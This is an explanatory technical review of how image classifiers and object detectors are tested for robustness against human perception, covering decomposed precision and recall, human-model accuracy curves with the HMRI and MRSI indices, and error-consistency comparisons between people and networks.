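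For a known climate, the tester could instead weight the test using weather records. Suppose a model loses 0.1 points in light frost and 6 points in heavy frost. If both are equally common in the test, it loses about 3 points on average. In a region where 95% of frosty mornings have light frost, the average loss is 0.4 points, and the model would meet a margin of 1 point. The human limit would hardly change, because the experiment looks for a drop in each interval of visual change separately. But the model would still lose 6 points on the worst mornings, so the tester should also check the heaviest frost within the limit separately.

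Knowing the camera narrows the test further. The manufacturer chooses the JPEG setting and can measure the sensor's noise in daylight and at dusk, so there is no reason to fail a model over compression the camera never applies. But measurements from a new camera won't cover its whole working life. *Robustness requirement coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) deals with robots and vehicles that must operate safely while components such as cameras degrade. The range of settings in their tests has to include a scratched lens and an ageing sensor.

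## The 2023 extension from classification to object detection

To steer around a pedestrian, a car needs the pedestrian's location, which a classifier's single label doesn't provide. Vehicles therefore use object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extended the human-derived requirements from classifiers to detectors by treating finding objects and labeling them as separate tasks.

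### What a detector can get wrong

The 2022 requirements compare a classifier's accuracy before and after a transformation. This works because a classifier gives exactly one answer per image, whereas a detector may return any number of boxes, including none. A detector can miss a person, draw a box where there is no object, or locate a person correctly but label the person a dog.

Researchers therefore measure a detector's precision and recall for each class of object. For the class "person", precision is the share of boxes labelled "person" that are correct, and recall is the share of people in the pictures that the detector found.

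They also need a rule for how well a box must fit. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detector's box *A* shares with the correct box *B*, divided by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

*Metric Decomposition*, a page of the study's online supplement, gives 0.5 as a typical minimum IoU. At that threshold, a box with the right label but an IoU of 0.4 counts as an error.

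Detectors attach a confidence score to each box. Raising the minimum confidence step by step gives a series of precision and recall values, which form a curve. The area under this curve is the average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is usually the main score reported for a detector.

### Splitting precision in two

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a box is both well placed and correctly named equals the chance that it is well placed, times the chance that a well-placed box has the right name. Hu and colleagues apply this to precision:

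$$\text{Precision}_D=\text{Precision}_L\times\text{Precision}_{C|L}$$

Here *D* stands for detection, *L* for localisation (finding the object) and *C*|*L* for classification given localisation (naming an object once found). For the class "person", localisation precision is the share of "person" boxes that fit an object of any class. Classification precision is the share of those boxes that contain a person.

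Suppose a set of street photographs shows 120 people. The table gives a detector's results on the clear photographs and two ways frost might change those results.

| | Clear | Frost, case A | Frost, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes labelled "person" | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, boxes that fit some object | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| Of these, boxes that fit a person | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| Localisation precision | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
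| Naming precision | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Detection precision | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

On the clear pictures, 0.80 × 0.90 gives 0.72, which is also the share of correct boxes (72 out of 100). This calculation doesn't require splitting the detector into separate parts, so the method also works on a network that finds and names objects in a single step.

In case B, every precision score is the same as before, but the detector finds only half as many people. A detector can keep its precision in frost by drawing fewer boxes, which is the last thing a pedestrian would want. A safety requirement therefore has to include recall, and recall splits in the same way. If the detector puts a good box around 90 of the 120 people and labels 72 of those 90 correctly, its recall is 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60. (The text of *Metric Decomposition* prints the same fraction for both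 parts of recall. The naming part should count only correctly labelled boxes in its numerator.)

### Why two passes guarantee a third

The theorem in the supplement is that a detector which meets the requirements for both parts also meets the requirement for the whole task. Let *m<sub>L</sub>* and *m<sub>C</sub>* be the scores for finding and naming on the original pictures, and let a prime mark the scores on the altered ones. None of these numbers is negative, so

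$$m'_L\ge m_L\ \text{ and }\ m'_C\ge m_C\quad\Rightarrow\quad m'_L\,m'_C\ \ge\ m_L\,m_C$$

The rest of the proof deals with the human limits, which can differ between parts of the task. If people tolerate frost up to a visual change of 0.8 when finding objects and 0.9 when naming them, *Reliability Requirements* sets the limit for the whole task at the smaller value, 0.8. But a detector could meet the naming requirement on average over changes up to 0.9 and fail it over changes up to 0.8, if good results on the most heavily frosted pictures offset poor results on the others. The procedure therefore requires the detector to meet the naming requirement over both ranges.

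Case A shows that the theorem doesn't work in reverse. Detection precision stays at 0.72, so the detector still meets the whole requirement, but its naming precision has fallen by 10 points. Hu and colleagues list this as a limitation. The two separate requirements are therefore stricter than the one they replace. Whether a developer should reject the detector in case A depends on what the labels are for, since better boxes don't make up for worse naming in a system that needs to tell people from bollards.

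The guarantee holds despite sampling error. A detector that truly fails the whole requirement must fail at least one of the two parts. If the test wrongly passes a failing part at most 5% of the time, such a detector will pass both parts at most 5% of the time.

Allowing a margin on finding and naming separately can produce a larger loss on the whole task. If each may fall by 1 point, from 0.80 to 0.79 and from 0.90 to 0.89, detection precision falls from 0.720 to 0.703, a loss of 1.7 points. To keep the total loss to 1 point, the developer would have to allow each part only about 0.6 points. The 2022 pass rule needs a margin, so anyone who combines it with separate requirements for finding and naming should set the margin for the whole task first and then divide it.

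### Splitting the human task

Hu and colleagues split the human experiment in the same way. On Mechanical Turk, some tasks asked people to locate objects, and others asked them to name an object that had already been located. Each task had a time limit. The experiments covered two transformations, frost and changes in brightness. The supplement's *Human Experiment* page has video demonstrations but no participant numbers, written instructions or time limits. Anyone who wants to reuse the estimates of how much visual change people tolerate would need the participant numbers and time limits, because both affect those estimates.

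The split is meant to make the comparison fairer. A machine produces a box and a label together, whereas a person has to draw the box and then choose the label. With a single time limit, someone who spent too long on the box might run out of time to label an object they had recognised at once.

Drawing a box still tests hand control as well as perception. If the box is the right size but 3 pixels too far right and 3 too low, its IoU is 0.89 for an object 100 pixels square and 0.32 for one 10 pixels square. The person has seen both objects equally well but fails on the small one. Like careless answers, such slips happen on clear pictures and can make the human-tolerated range too long.

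The naming task has a different problem because people name objects that somebody else has located, while a detector's naming score covers only the objects it found itself. Suppose a detector finds 60 nearby and 40 distant people in clear pictures and labels 57 and 28 of them correctly, or 85% overall. In frost it finds only the nearby people and labels 54 of the 60 correctly. Its naming score rises to 90%, although it has become worse at naming nearby people and no longer finds the distant ones. Its localisation recall would fall, so the naming score shouldn't be read alone.

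To turn the answers into limits, the team tested precision and recall separately for a significant drop and kept the smaller of the two limits. In principle, the tests should be run at every point on the precision-recall curve, but the human data don't cover all of it, so the team applied the limit from the point with the most data to the whole curve.

The program described in *Download DecompoVision* estimates a separate limit for each combination of object class and transformation, such as people in frost. Separate limits make sense because a bus is easier to make out than a bottle, but the number of limits grows quickly. PASCAL VOC, the public photograph collection used in the study, has labels for 20 classes. Covering all of them under the eight transformations used in 2022 would take 160 limits for finding objects and another 160 for naming them.

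### Reusing the answers for outlines

Some of this cost can be shared with another task. Instance segmentation means finding each object, naming it and tracing its exact outline. Its precision has three factors:

$$\text{Precision}_I=\text{Precision}_L\times\text{Precision}_{C|L}\times\text{Precision}_{S|C,L}$$

Only the last factor, for the outline, is new, so Hu and colleagues gave people the box and the label and asked them only to draw the outline. They reused the existing answers for finding and naming objects, and report that this can cut experiment time by 33%.

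The paper doesn't break down the reported saving. If the figure compares running both experiments in full with running each of the three tasks once, then drawing outlines took about as long as finding and naming objects combined. If all three tasks had taken equally long, the saving would have been 40%. Either way, the saving comes from reuse, so a developer who needs only a detector doesn't benefit.

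Outlines need their own human data because a limit based on how well people draw boxes could be wrong for them. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared people's work on the two tasks in remotely sensed images. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.08 higher for detection than for segmentation. In one set-up, they tended to draw outlines too large.

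Reuse also saves computing time when the model works in stages. Mask R-CNN, a common design, first detects objects and then outlines them, so a tester can reuse the detection results. In the team's measurements, a full check of instance segmentation took 692 seconds. If the detection results are already available, the remaining steps add up to about 181 seconds. The human experiments require more resources than this computation.

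### Two detectors with the same score

The team tested 13 widely used detectors. Its presentation highlights two, both built on the network ResNet-101, that have the same average precision for detecting people in PASCAL VOC. The last two rows of the table show how well each detector satisfies the requirement for that part, on a scale from 0 to 1. These values aren't precisions, so multiplying them doesn't give the average precision.

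| | R101-C4-3x | R101-DC5-3x |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Finding people | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Naming people | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Average precision alone gives an engineer no basis for choosing between R101-DC5-3x and R101-C4-3x. With separate scores for finding and naming objects, the engineer could pick R101-DC5-3x for a system that brakes for any obstacle, whatever its label, and R101-C4-3x for one that has to predict whether something at the kerb will walk into the road. But R101-DC5-3x leads in finding by only 0.04, which could easily be luck, while R101-C4-3x leads in naming by 0.11. R101-C4-3x therefore looks like the better choice unless the labels hardly matter.

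Based on these scores, an engineer who had already chosen R101-DC5-3x could start improving it by training it to label people correctly in altered images, which may require only new labels for existing boxes.

Hu and colleagues go a little too far in taking the table as evidence that the two detectors differ in their ability to find and name objects, because the requirements concern only how well performance holds up when a picture changes. The engineer should also look at each detector's precision and recall on clear pictures.

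### What counts as finding something

The localisation score combines detecting an object with drawing a tight box around it, and a detector can do one well and the other badly. *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?* (2020) gives an example with four detectors and five people. Detector A finds four people with an IoU of 0.8 each, and B finds four with 0.55. C finds one person with a perfect box, and D finds all five with an IoU of 0.3. Under the 0.5 rule, A and B score four people each, C scores one and D scores none. But D is the only detector that found all five people, and it might well be the best of the four for emergency braking.

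IoU also doesn't distinguish between boxes that are too small and boxes that are too large. A box that covers half of a pedestrian and a box twice the pedestrian's size both have an IoU of 0.5, but a car that steers around the small box could hit the uncovered half. *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (2022) tested such pairs on people and found that their judgements of box quality don't follow IoU.

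For some uses, the exact position of a box hardly matters. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) had people count objects with the help of a detector's boxes. Badly placed boxes had no significant effect on how accurately people counted or how much they trusted the system. Steering requires more accurate positions than counting does, so a developer should choose the minimum IoU for the task and then measure the human limit with the same minimum.

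### Scores that don't divide

The method applies only to tasks that can be split into a sequence of simpler ones, and only to scores that can be split the same way. Hu and colleagues say that predicting where a moving object will go and finding the object that a sentence describes are also tasks of this kind. A score that averages over classes can't be split directly, but they prove a second theorem for it in the supplement, using the fact that an average can't fall if none of its components does.

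Some reasonable safety rules fall outside both theorems. One such rule allows at most eight wrong labels per hundred pictures. A detector that finds 80 objects in those pictures and labels 90% of them correctly makes eight errors and complies. If it then finds 100 objects and still labels 90% correctly, it makes ten errors and breaks the rule, even though it has become better at finding objects and no worse at labeling them. A developer who needs such a limit has to test the whole detector against it.

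## The 2024 comparison of human and machine accuracy curves

Each human limit from 2022 is the single level of visual change at which people's extra mistakes become frequent enough for a statistical test to detect. In 2024, Shen and colleagues, a Toronto and Waterloo team that includes Hu, measured how accurately people recognise objects at every level of visual change from 0 to 1, and compared the resulting curve with the same curve for 21 neural networks.

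They mainly criticised benchmarks such as ImageNet-C for testing only a few preset strengths of each transformation. An accuracy curve also avoids two weaknesses of the 2022 limits. The limits tend to fall as the experiment grows, whereas more data make a curve more precise. A limit also leaves out the pictures beyond it, in which people make more mistakes but still recognise many objects.

### From answers to a curve

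The study covers 14 transformations: four kinds of noise, six kinds of blur, frost, brightness and two changes of colour. The 7,718 participants worked on Mechanical Turk. They saw each picture as briefly as in 2022, but chose among the 16 Tübingen categories rather than between "car" and "not car". They gave about 70,000 answers on altered pictures, or roughly 5,000 per transformation, and 50,000 on originals. Each person gave roughly 15 answers in total.

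The procedure for estimating a network's curve has five steps, and the human answers go through the last four.

1. Draw a picture and a setting at random, alter the picture and compute its visual change.
2. Sort the altered pictures into 40 bins by visual change.
3. In each bin with enough pictures, calculate the share of correct answers.
4. Fit a monotone smoothing spline, a smooth curve that can fall or stay level but never rise. It starts at the accuracy on unaltered pictures.
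5. Calculate the area under the curve.

If *s*(*v*) is the height of the curve at visual change *v*, the area is

$$A=\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv$$

This is the average accuracy when every level of visual change counts equally. A developer can weight the levels differently, for instance to emphasise heavy snow for a vehicle that will work in the Arctic. A second curve shows prediction consistency, which is the share of pictures that keep their original label rather than the share labelled correctly.

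This solves a problem with the 2022 test, in which the result depended on whether the tester uniformly sampled the standard deviation of the noise or its variance. In the 2024 comparison, that choice affects only how many pictures land in each bin, so the curve stays the same as long as each bin has enough pictures.

The rule that the curve may never rise makes sense for people, but less obviously for machines. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, could name the distortion in a picture and its strength. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did well at the mildest and strongest of five levels and worse in between. Naming distortions is a different task from recognising objects, but if a classifier had a similar dip, the spline would smooth it away, so a tester should also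 look at the raw bins.

### Two indices

One curve can lie above another at some levels of visual change and below it at others. Shen and colleagues therefore use two indices. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) measures how far the model falls short of people, and the model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures how far it exceeds them. Let *s<sup>h</sup>* be the human curve and *s<sup>m</sup>* the model's, with areas *A<sup>h</sup>* and *A<sup>m</sup>*. Then

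$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,s^h(v)-s^m(v))\,dv}{A^h}$$

$$\text{MRSI}=\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,s^m(v)-s^h(v))\,dv}{A^m}$$

Suppose that people are 90% accurate up to a visual change of 0.8, and that their accuracy then falls linearly to 10% at 1. Suppose also that a model is 80% accurate up to 0.8 and 50% accurate beyond it. The two curves cross at 0.9.

| Visual change | Area, people | Area, model | People's lead | Model's lead |
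|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

HMRI is 1 − 0.10/0.82, or about 0.88, and MRSI is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03.

Dividing the model's area by the human area would give 0.90, slightly more than the HMRI, because in that ratio the model's advantage over humans on nearly destroyed pictures offsets its mistakes on clearer ones. The HMRI excludes that advantage. This matters for a safety requirement because recognising pedestrians no human driver could have seen doesn't make up for missing those any driver would have seen.

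### What the preset strengths miss

Shen and colleagues measured how much of the scale ImageNet-C covers by counting the bins that contain at least 20 of its pictures. The table compares this count with the one for their own test sets, which have 50,000 pictures per transformation, a fifth as many as ImageNet-C.

| Transformation | ImageNet-C (% of range) | Random settings (% of range) |
|---|---|---|
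| Brightness | 59.0 | 100 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

(The percentages are multiples of 1/39, not 1/40. The published formula puts a picture in the last bin only if its visual change is exactly 1, which leaves 39 bins in practice.)

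Even with random settings, few pictures with shot noise or impulse noise have a small visual change, because the noise grows so fast with the setting. The curve therefore has to be estimated between its known starting point and the data for larger changes.

For defocus blur, ImageNet-C has no pictures with a visual change above 0.8. The 2022 experiment put the human limit for recognising cars under defocus blur at 0.98, so even the benchmark's most blurred pictures are well within the range that people tolerate. For Gaussian noise, the benchmark instead has almost no pictures with a visual change below 0.5.

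These gaps can change which network looks better. Two versions of the NoisyMix network have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the newer version has a larger area under its curve. SIN, a network trained on images whose textures were replaced with those of paintings, scores higher than the related network SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but has a smaller area under its curve. These cases are better evidence than the ranking changes reported in 2022 because both scores here are accuracies.

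### People against 21 networks

None of the networks (the paper's count is 21, but it lists 19) matched human accuracy over the whole range. Three came closest under Gaussian noise: DINOv2-giant, a version of the vision transformer DeiT-B, and a version of ConvNeXt-L trained to resist attacks. All three were more accurate than people when visual change exceeded 0.85. The gap between humans and networks was largest for blur, as it had been in the 2021 re-test of 52 networks.

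Shen and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are the most promising design for reaching human robustness. They may be right, but one of their top three models, ConvNeXt, is a convolutional network, an older type that scans a picture with small filters.

The same three networks reached an HMRI of 1 for prediction consistency under both Gaussian and uniform noise. This is less impressive than it sounds because human consistency, as in 2022, means agreement between different people. That agreement is below 1 even on clear pictures, where a network's curve starts at 1, which is why every network beat people on consistency when the noise was slight.

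The accuracy gap may also be overstated. For ResNet-50 under median blur, MRSI is 0.000, so the network never had a noticeable lead over people, even on pictures with hardly any blur. This is odd because networks usually do better than people on clear pictures when both choose among 16 broad categories. Li and colleagues report that a large vision transformer classified 99.8% of unaltered pictures correctly in a similar 16-way task. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that models typically exceeded human accuracy on clear and lightly altered pictures. Perhaps the conversion from the networks' 1,000 labels to 16 counted some right answers as wrong, which would lower every network's curve. Anyone who reuses the method should first check the left end of each curve, which shows accuracy on clear pictures.

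### What retraining achieved

Shen and colleagues then retrained two networks on about 12,000 altered training pictures. Around five passes through the pictures were usually enough. The table gives the accuracy results.

| Network and transformation | Average accuracy, before | After | HMRI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, median blur | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.635 | 0.828 |
| ResNet-50, frost | 0.429 | 0.575 | 0.521 | 0.690 |
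| ResNet-50, glass blur | 0.468 | 0.647 | 0.569 | 0.770 |
| SIN, median blur | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.624 | 0.774 |
| SIN, frost | 0.423 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.625 |
| SIN, glass blur | 0.334 | 0.572 | 0.407 | 0.687 |

HMRI for consistency also rose, to between 0.77 and 0.87. The human averages can be calculated from the published figures using *A<sup>h</sup>* = *A<sup>m</sup>*(1 − MRSI)/HMRI, which follows from the two definitions. They are about 0.84 for median blur, 0.81 for frost and 0.82 for glass blur, so both networks were still well behind humans after retraining.

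The gains are large for so little training, but they don't show that, as the paper suggests, random settings are better training material than preset ones. Both networks were retrained on the transformations used in the test, and such training had already produced large gains in the Tübingen experiments. Isolating the effect of the wider range would require retraining a third network on ImageNet-C's five strengths and comparing it with the other two.

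### Transformations that people treat alike

Shen and colleagues estimate that measuring a human curve for one transformation takes about 5.6 hours of viewing and answering. Some of that work may be unnecessary, because several of the human curves were nearly the same. The researchers treated two curves as alike if their 83% confidence intervals overlapped. By this rule, the curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise were alike, as were those for Gaussian, defocus, glass, median and simple blur. Motion blur, frost, brightness and the colour changes each had a distinct curve.

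The Tübingen team never tested people on impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise. The 2024 data support the assumption that people who cope with uniform noise can also cope with impulse noise.

The results give less support to a shortcut in the 2022 study, which used frost to represent the blur of frosted glass because both belong to the same entry in the hazard checklist. People's accuracy curve for glass blur matches those for the other blurs and differs from the one for frost. People's responses evidently depend more on how a transformation changes the picture than on its physical cause.

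The networks' accuracy under Gaussian and uniform noise didn't differ significantly up to a visual change of 0.8. Beyond that, where human accuracy falls quickly, the networks were more accurate under uniform noise, and most had higher HMRI and MRSI for it. A developer can therefore reuse a human curve within a group of noises, but still has to test the classifier on each noise in the group.

For new transformations, Shen and colleagues propose a short screening test. People look at altered pictures and judge whether the same transformation produced them. If their answers are no better than chance, the two transformations count as visually similar, and researchers can use the human curve from one for the other. Testing each pair took less than a minute.

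The test's speed is also its weakness, because one person might answer only 20 such questions in a minute and would need at least 15 right answers for a significant result. Someone who can tell the two transformations apart 65% of the time would score below 15 in about three of every four tests, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the transformations are similar. It would be safer to call two transformations similar only if the data rule out an accuracy of, say, 60% or more.

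The outcome also depends on who takes the test. Shen and colleagues recommend people with normal eyesight and some knowledge of image distortions. But even the three imaging professionals in the study by Goyal and colleagues agreed with one another only moderately, and they averaged 60.2% when picking a distortion and its strength from four options. Software can't yet replace people. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human judgements of contrast, colourfulness and overall preference, and no model consistently matched people on all three.

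The screening test also misses transformations that look different but are equally hard, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Xu and colleagues found such cases by measuring difficulty from human accuracy instead of from the picture. They converted each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and computed

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{altered}}-\bar l_{\text{clear}}}{s_{\text{clear}}}$$

where *l̄* is the average logit over observers and *s*<sub>clear</sub> is the standard deviation of the logits for clear pictures. On this scale, one eidolon distortion, one high-pass filter and one blur came out about equally hard, although nobody would confuse them. Missing such a match costs only money, because the developer runs a human experiment that wasn't needed. Two transformations that look alike but differ in difficulty would be more dangerous, since the borrowed curve would then be wrong.

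### HMRI as a pass mark

Using HMRI as a requirement involves setting a minimum value for the classifier. The natural choice is 1, which means the classifier is at least as accurate as the average participant at every level of visual change.

HMRI = 1 and correctness preservation are different requirements. A classifier that falls from 99% to 95% where people stay at 90% meets HMRI = 1 but fails correctness preservation. Up to a visual change of 0.8, the model in the worked example preserves correctness because it loses no accuracy, but it fails HMRI = 1 because it is always 10 points behind people. A developer who wants the machine to replace a person should care more about failing HMRI = 1.

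A model that equals human performance will almost never score exactly 1 on HMRI, because the accuracy curves are estimates. The index counts every stretch where the human curve happens to be higher and ignores those where it is lower. If chance differences between the two curves had a standard deviation of 2 points, the apparent human lead would average about 0.8 points, and the index would be about 0.99.

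Lowering the pass mark to allow for this creates another problem, because very different models can have the same score. With the human curve from the example, models A and B both have an HMRI of about 0.90. Model A follows the human curve but is never more than 80% accurate. Model B matches people exactly up to a visual change of 0.8, then drops immediately to 10%. Model A makes twice as many mistakes as people on light frost, while model B fails in heavy frost, with 10% accuracy at a visual change of 0.85, where people are still 70% accurate. The index also averages over 16 categories, so good results on clocks can offset bad ones on bicycles.

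A requirement would be better based on the curves themselves, with a margin like the one needed for the 2022 rules. People could outperform the model by no more than that margin at each level of visual change and in each category that matters. HMRI would remain useful for ranking models and tracking progress.

### Where models stand in 2025 and 2026

The networks in the 2024 comparison are now old, and larger ones did better even then. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, tested more than 1,200 models with noise confined to a narrow band of detail sizes. Earlier work had found that noise disrupts human recognition mainly within a band one octave wide, in which the finest detail is half the size of the coarsest. The bands for networks were two to four times as wide. Larger models and those trained on more data had narrower bands, and several matched or outperformed people.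 Models with narrower bands tended to be more accurate on altered pictures, but the correlation of −0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation between models.

The clearest direct comparison is the 2025 laboratory study by Li and colleagues, which used six deliberately strange transformations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five strengths of each transformation. "Best network" means the listed image classifier that was most accurate on that transformation.

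| Transformation | Average person | Best person | Best network | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photographs | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Redrawn in vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Digital glitches | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Covered with small picture patches | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
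| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

Networks are far more accurate than people when something covers the object or the brightness varies across the picture, and about as accurate as the best person otherwise. Some of this lead probably comes from using the background. At the highest strength, the covering patches hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks classify such pictures from what remains visible around it. This often works for boats, which are usually on water, but a self-driving car that relied on pavements to recognise pedestrians would miss a pedestrian on a motorway.

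People may still outperform models on images with ordinary blur. When Xu and colleagues re-analysed the Tübingen group's data, people often beat the models under strong blur, and their accuracy varied less from one transformation to another than the models' did. But the models included older designs such as VGG and CLIP, so the analysis doesn't show how the newest ones compare with people.

Current vision-language models lose little accuracy to noise. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten of them on questions about spatial and physical reasoning, using noise with a standard deviation of up to 40, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy went from 64.1% to 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 50.8% to 49.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 62.4% to 56.2% for Claude Opus 5. At a standard deviation of 15, the largest loss was about 4 points. VGG-16 had lost 46 points to noise of roughly that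 size in the Tübingen experiment, although on low-contrast pictures and a different task. The drop alone can't show whether the current models match people, who might lose nothing at all.

Seeing also involves more than recognising objects. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about unaltered pictures. Three people had answered each question correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% in at least one of three tries. It reached 83.4% on telling similar things apart but only 27.5% on counting. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already found easy, so these figures exaggerate how often models fail in general. They do show that a model with a good average can have a serious weakness. This matters for a car, which may need to count the people crossing as well as recognise them.

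A model with near-perfect average accuracy can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 text and picture questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. The questions were developed from seeds on which at least one model had failed, so they too are harder for models than a random sample would be.

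The same gap can arise in a test of altered pictures. Suppose two classifiers each see 100 objects under four slightly different amounts of frost, and each gets 97% of the 400 pictures right. One gets all four pictures of three objects wrong, while the other gets one picture wrong for each of 12 objects. Their accuracy curves could be identical, but the first classifier would be more dangerous in a car that tracks objects over many frames, because no later frame would correct the mistake. The second would be worse for a system that acts on a single picture.

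A model can also give consistent answers without using the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred pictures in seven steps for three small models and found that many answers never changed, even when object outlines were indistinguishable. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), models kept answering questions about charts that people could barely read, and the answers were often wrong. High prediction consistency may therefore reflect a guess from the wording of the question. A tester can check by replacing the picture with a plain grey one, since an answer that stays the same may never have depended on the picture.

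## Studies of whether people and machines fail on the same images

The 2024 accuracy curves show how many pictures people and networks recognise at each level of visual change, but not which ones. Suppose a person and a machine label the same 1,000 frosted pictures and each gets 900 right. If their errors are independent, the person also mislabels 10 of the 100 pictures the machine gets wrong, leaving 90 that only the person recognises. If they share 50 errors, only 50 such pictures remain. The machine is 90% accurate in both cases, so a test that only sets a minimum accuracy would give the same result for both.

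### Counting shared errors

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed error consistency, a measure of the overlap between the images that people and machines get wrong. It is Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, computed only from whether each answer was right or wrong.

When the person and the machine share 50 errors, both succeed on 850 pictures and both fail on 50, so their results match on 900 of the 1,000. The observed agreement is 0.90. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures anyway, because both are usually right. With independent errors, they would both succeed on 0.9 × 0.9 of the pictures and both fail on 0.1 × 0.1, which gives an expected agreement of 0.82. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most that was possible:

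$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

The table shows how κ changes with the number of shared errors when both get 900 pictures right.

| Shared errors | Pictures that only the machine misses | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

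If the person and the machine have the same accuracy *p*, the share of pictures that only the machine misses is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − κ). For *p* = 0.9 and κ = 0.44, this gives the 5% in the example.

The value of κ doesn't depend on which wrong label an observer chose, so a person who calls a car a truck and a machine that calls it a bird count as agreeing. It can reach 1 only if the two observers are equally accurate, because otherwise the less accurate one must get some images wrong that the other gets right.

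### What the Tübingen studies found

The 2020 study used answers from ten people who had all seen the same altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each. The pictures were 160 silhouettes, 160 line drawings and 1,280 "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Sixteen standard networks and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, labelled the same pictures.

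On the cue conflict pictures, the average κ between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.066 between CORnet-S and people. The two networks agreed with each other far more, with a κ of 0.711. In all three experiments, networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably recognise objects in different ways.

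That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison of 0.331 with 0.068 exaggerates the evidence for it. With shape as the right answer, people got about 78% of the cue conflict pictures right and ResNet-50 got 18%. Observed agreement can't exceed 1 minus the difference between the accuracies, so the maximum possible κ was about 0.12. ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half of that maximum. The difference in accuracy is good evidence that the network relies on texture where people rely on shape, but κ adds little to that evidence.

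Testing whether this held for noise and blur required new human data, because the 2018 experiments had shown different pictures to different people. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated those experiments with the same pictures for every observer. They also included five sets of sketches, silhouettes and similar pictures, for a total of 17 datasets and 85,120 answers from 90 people. This is the re-test of 52 networks in which some reached near-human robustness. To calculate κ, the team left out the easiest setting of each transformation and any setting at which people scored below 20%, since the errors of people who are guessing have no pattern.

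The table gives results for five of the networks, averaged over the datasets.

| Network | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 0.829 | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 0.708 | 0.281 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on 940 million images | 0.698 | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.559 | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 0.434 | 0.165 |

These scores are dated, since AlexNet is from 2012 and the newest of the networks is from about 2021, but they show that a network can be much more accurate than another without making errors much more like people's. Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet and more accurate than people, but its errors matched people's barely better than AlexNet's did. CLIP had the highest κ of all 52 networks and the accuracies closest to people's, but κ was clearly higher between people than between CLIP and people.

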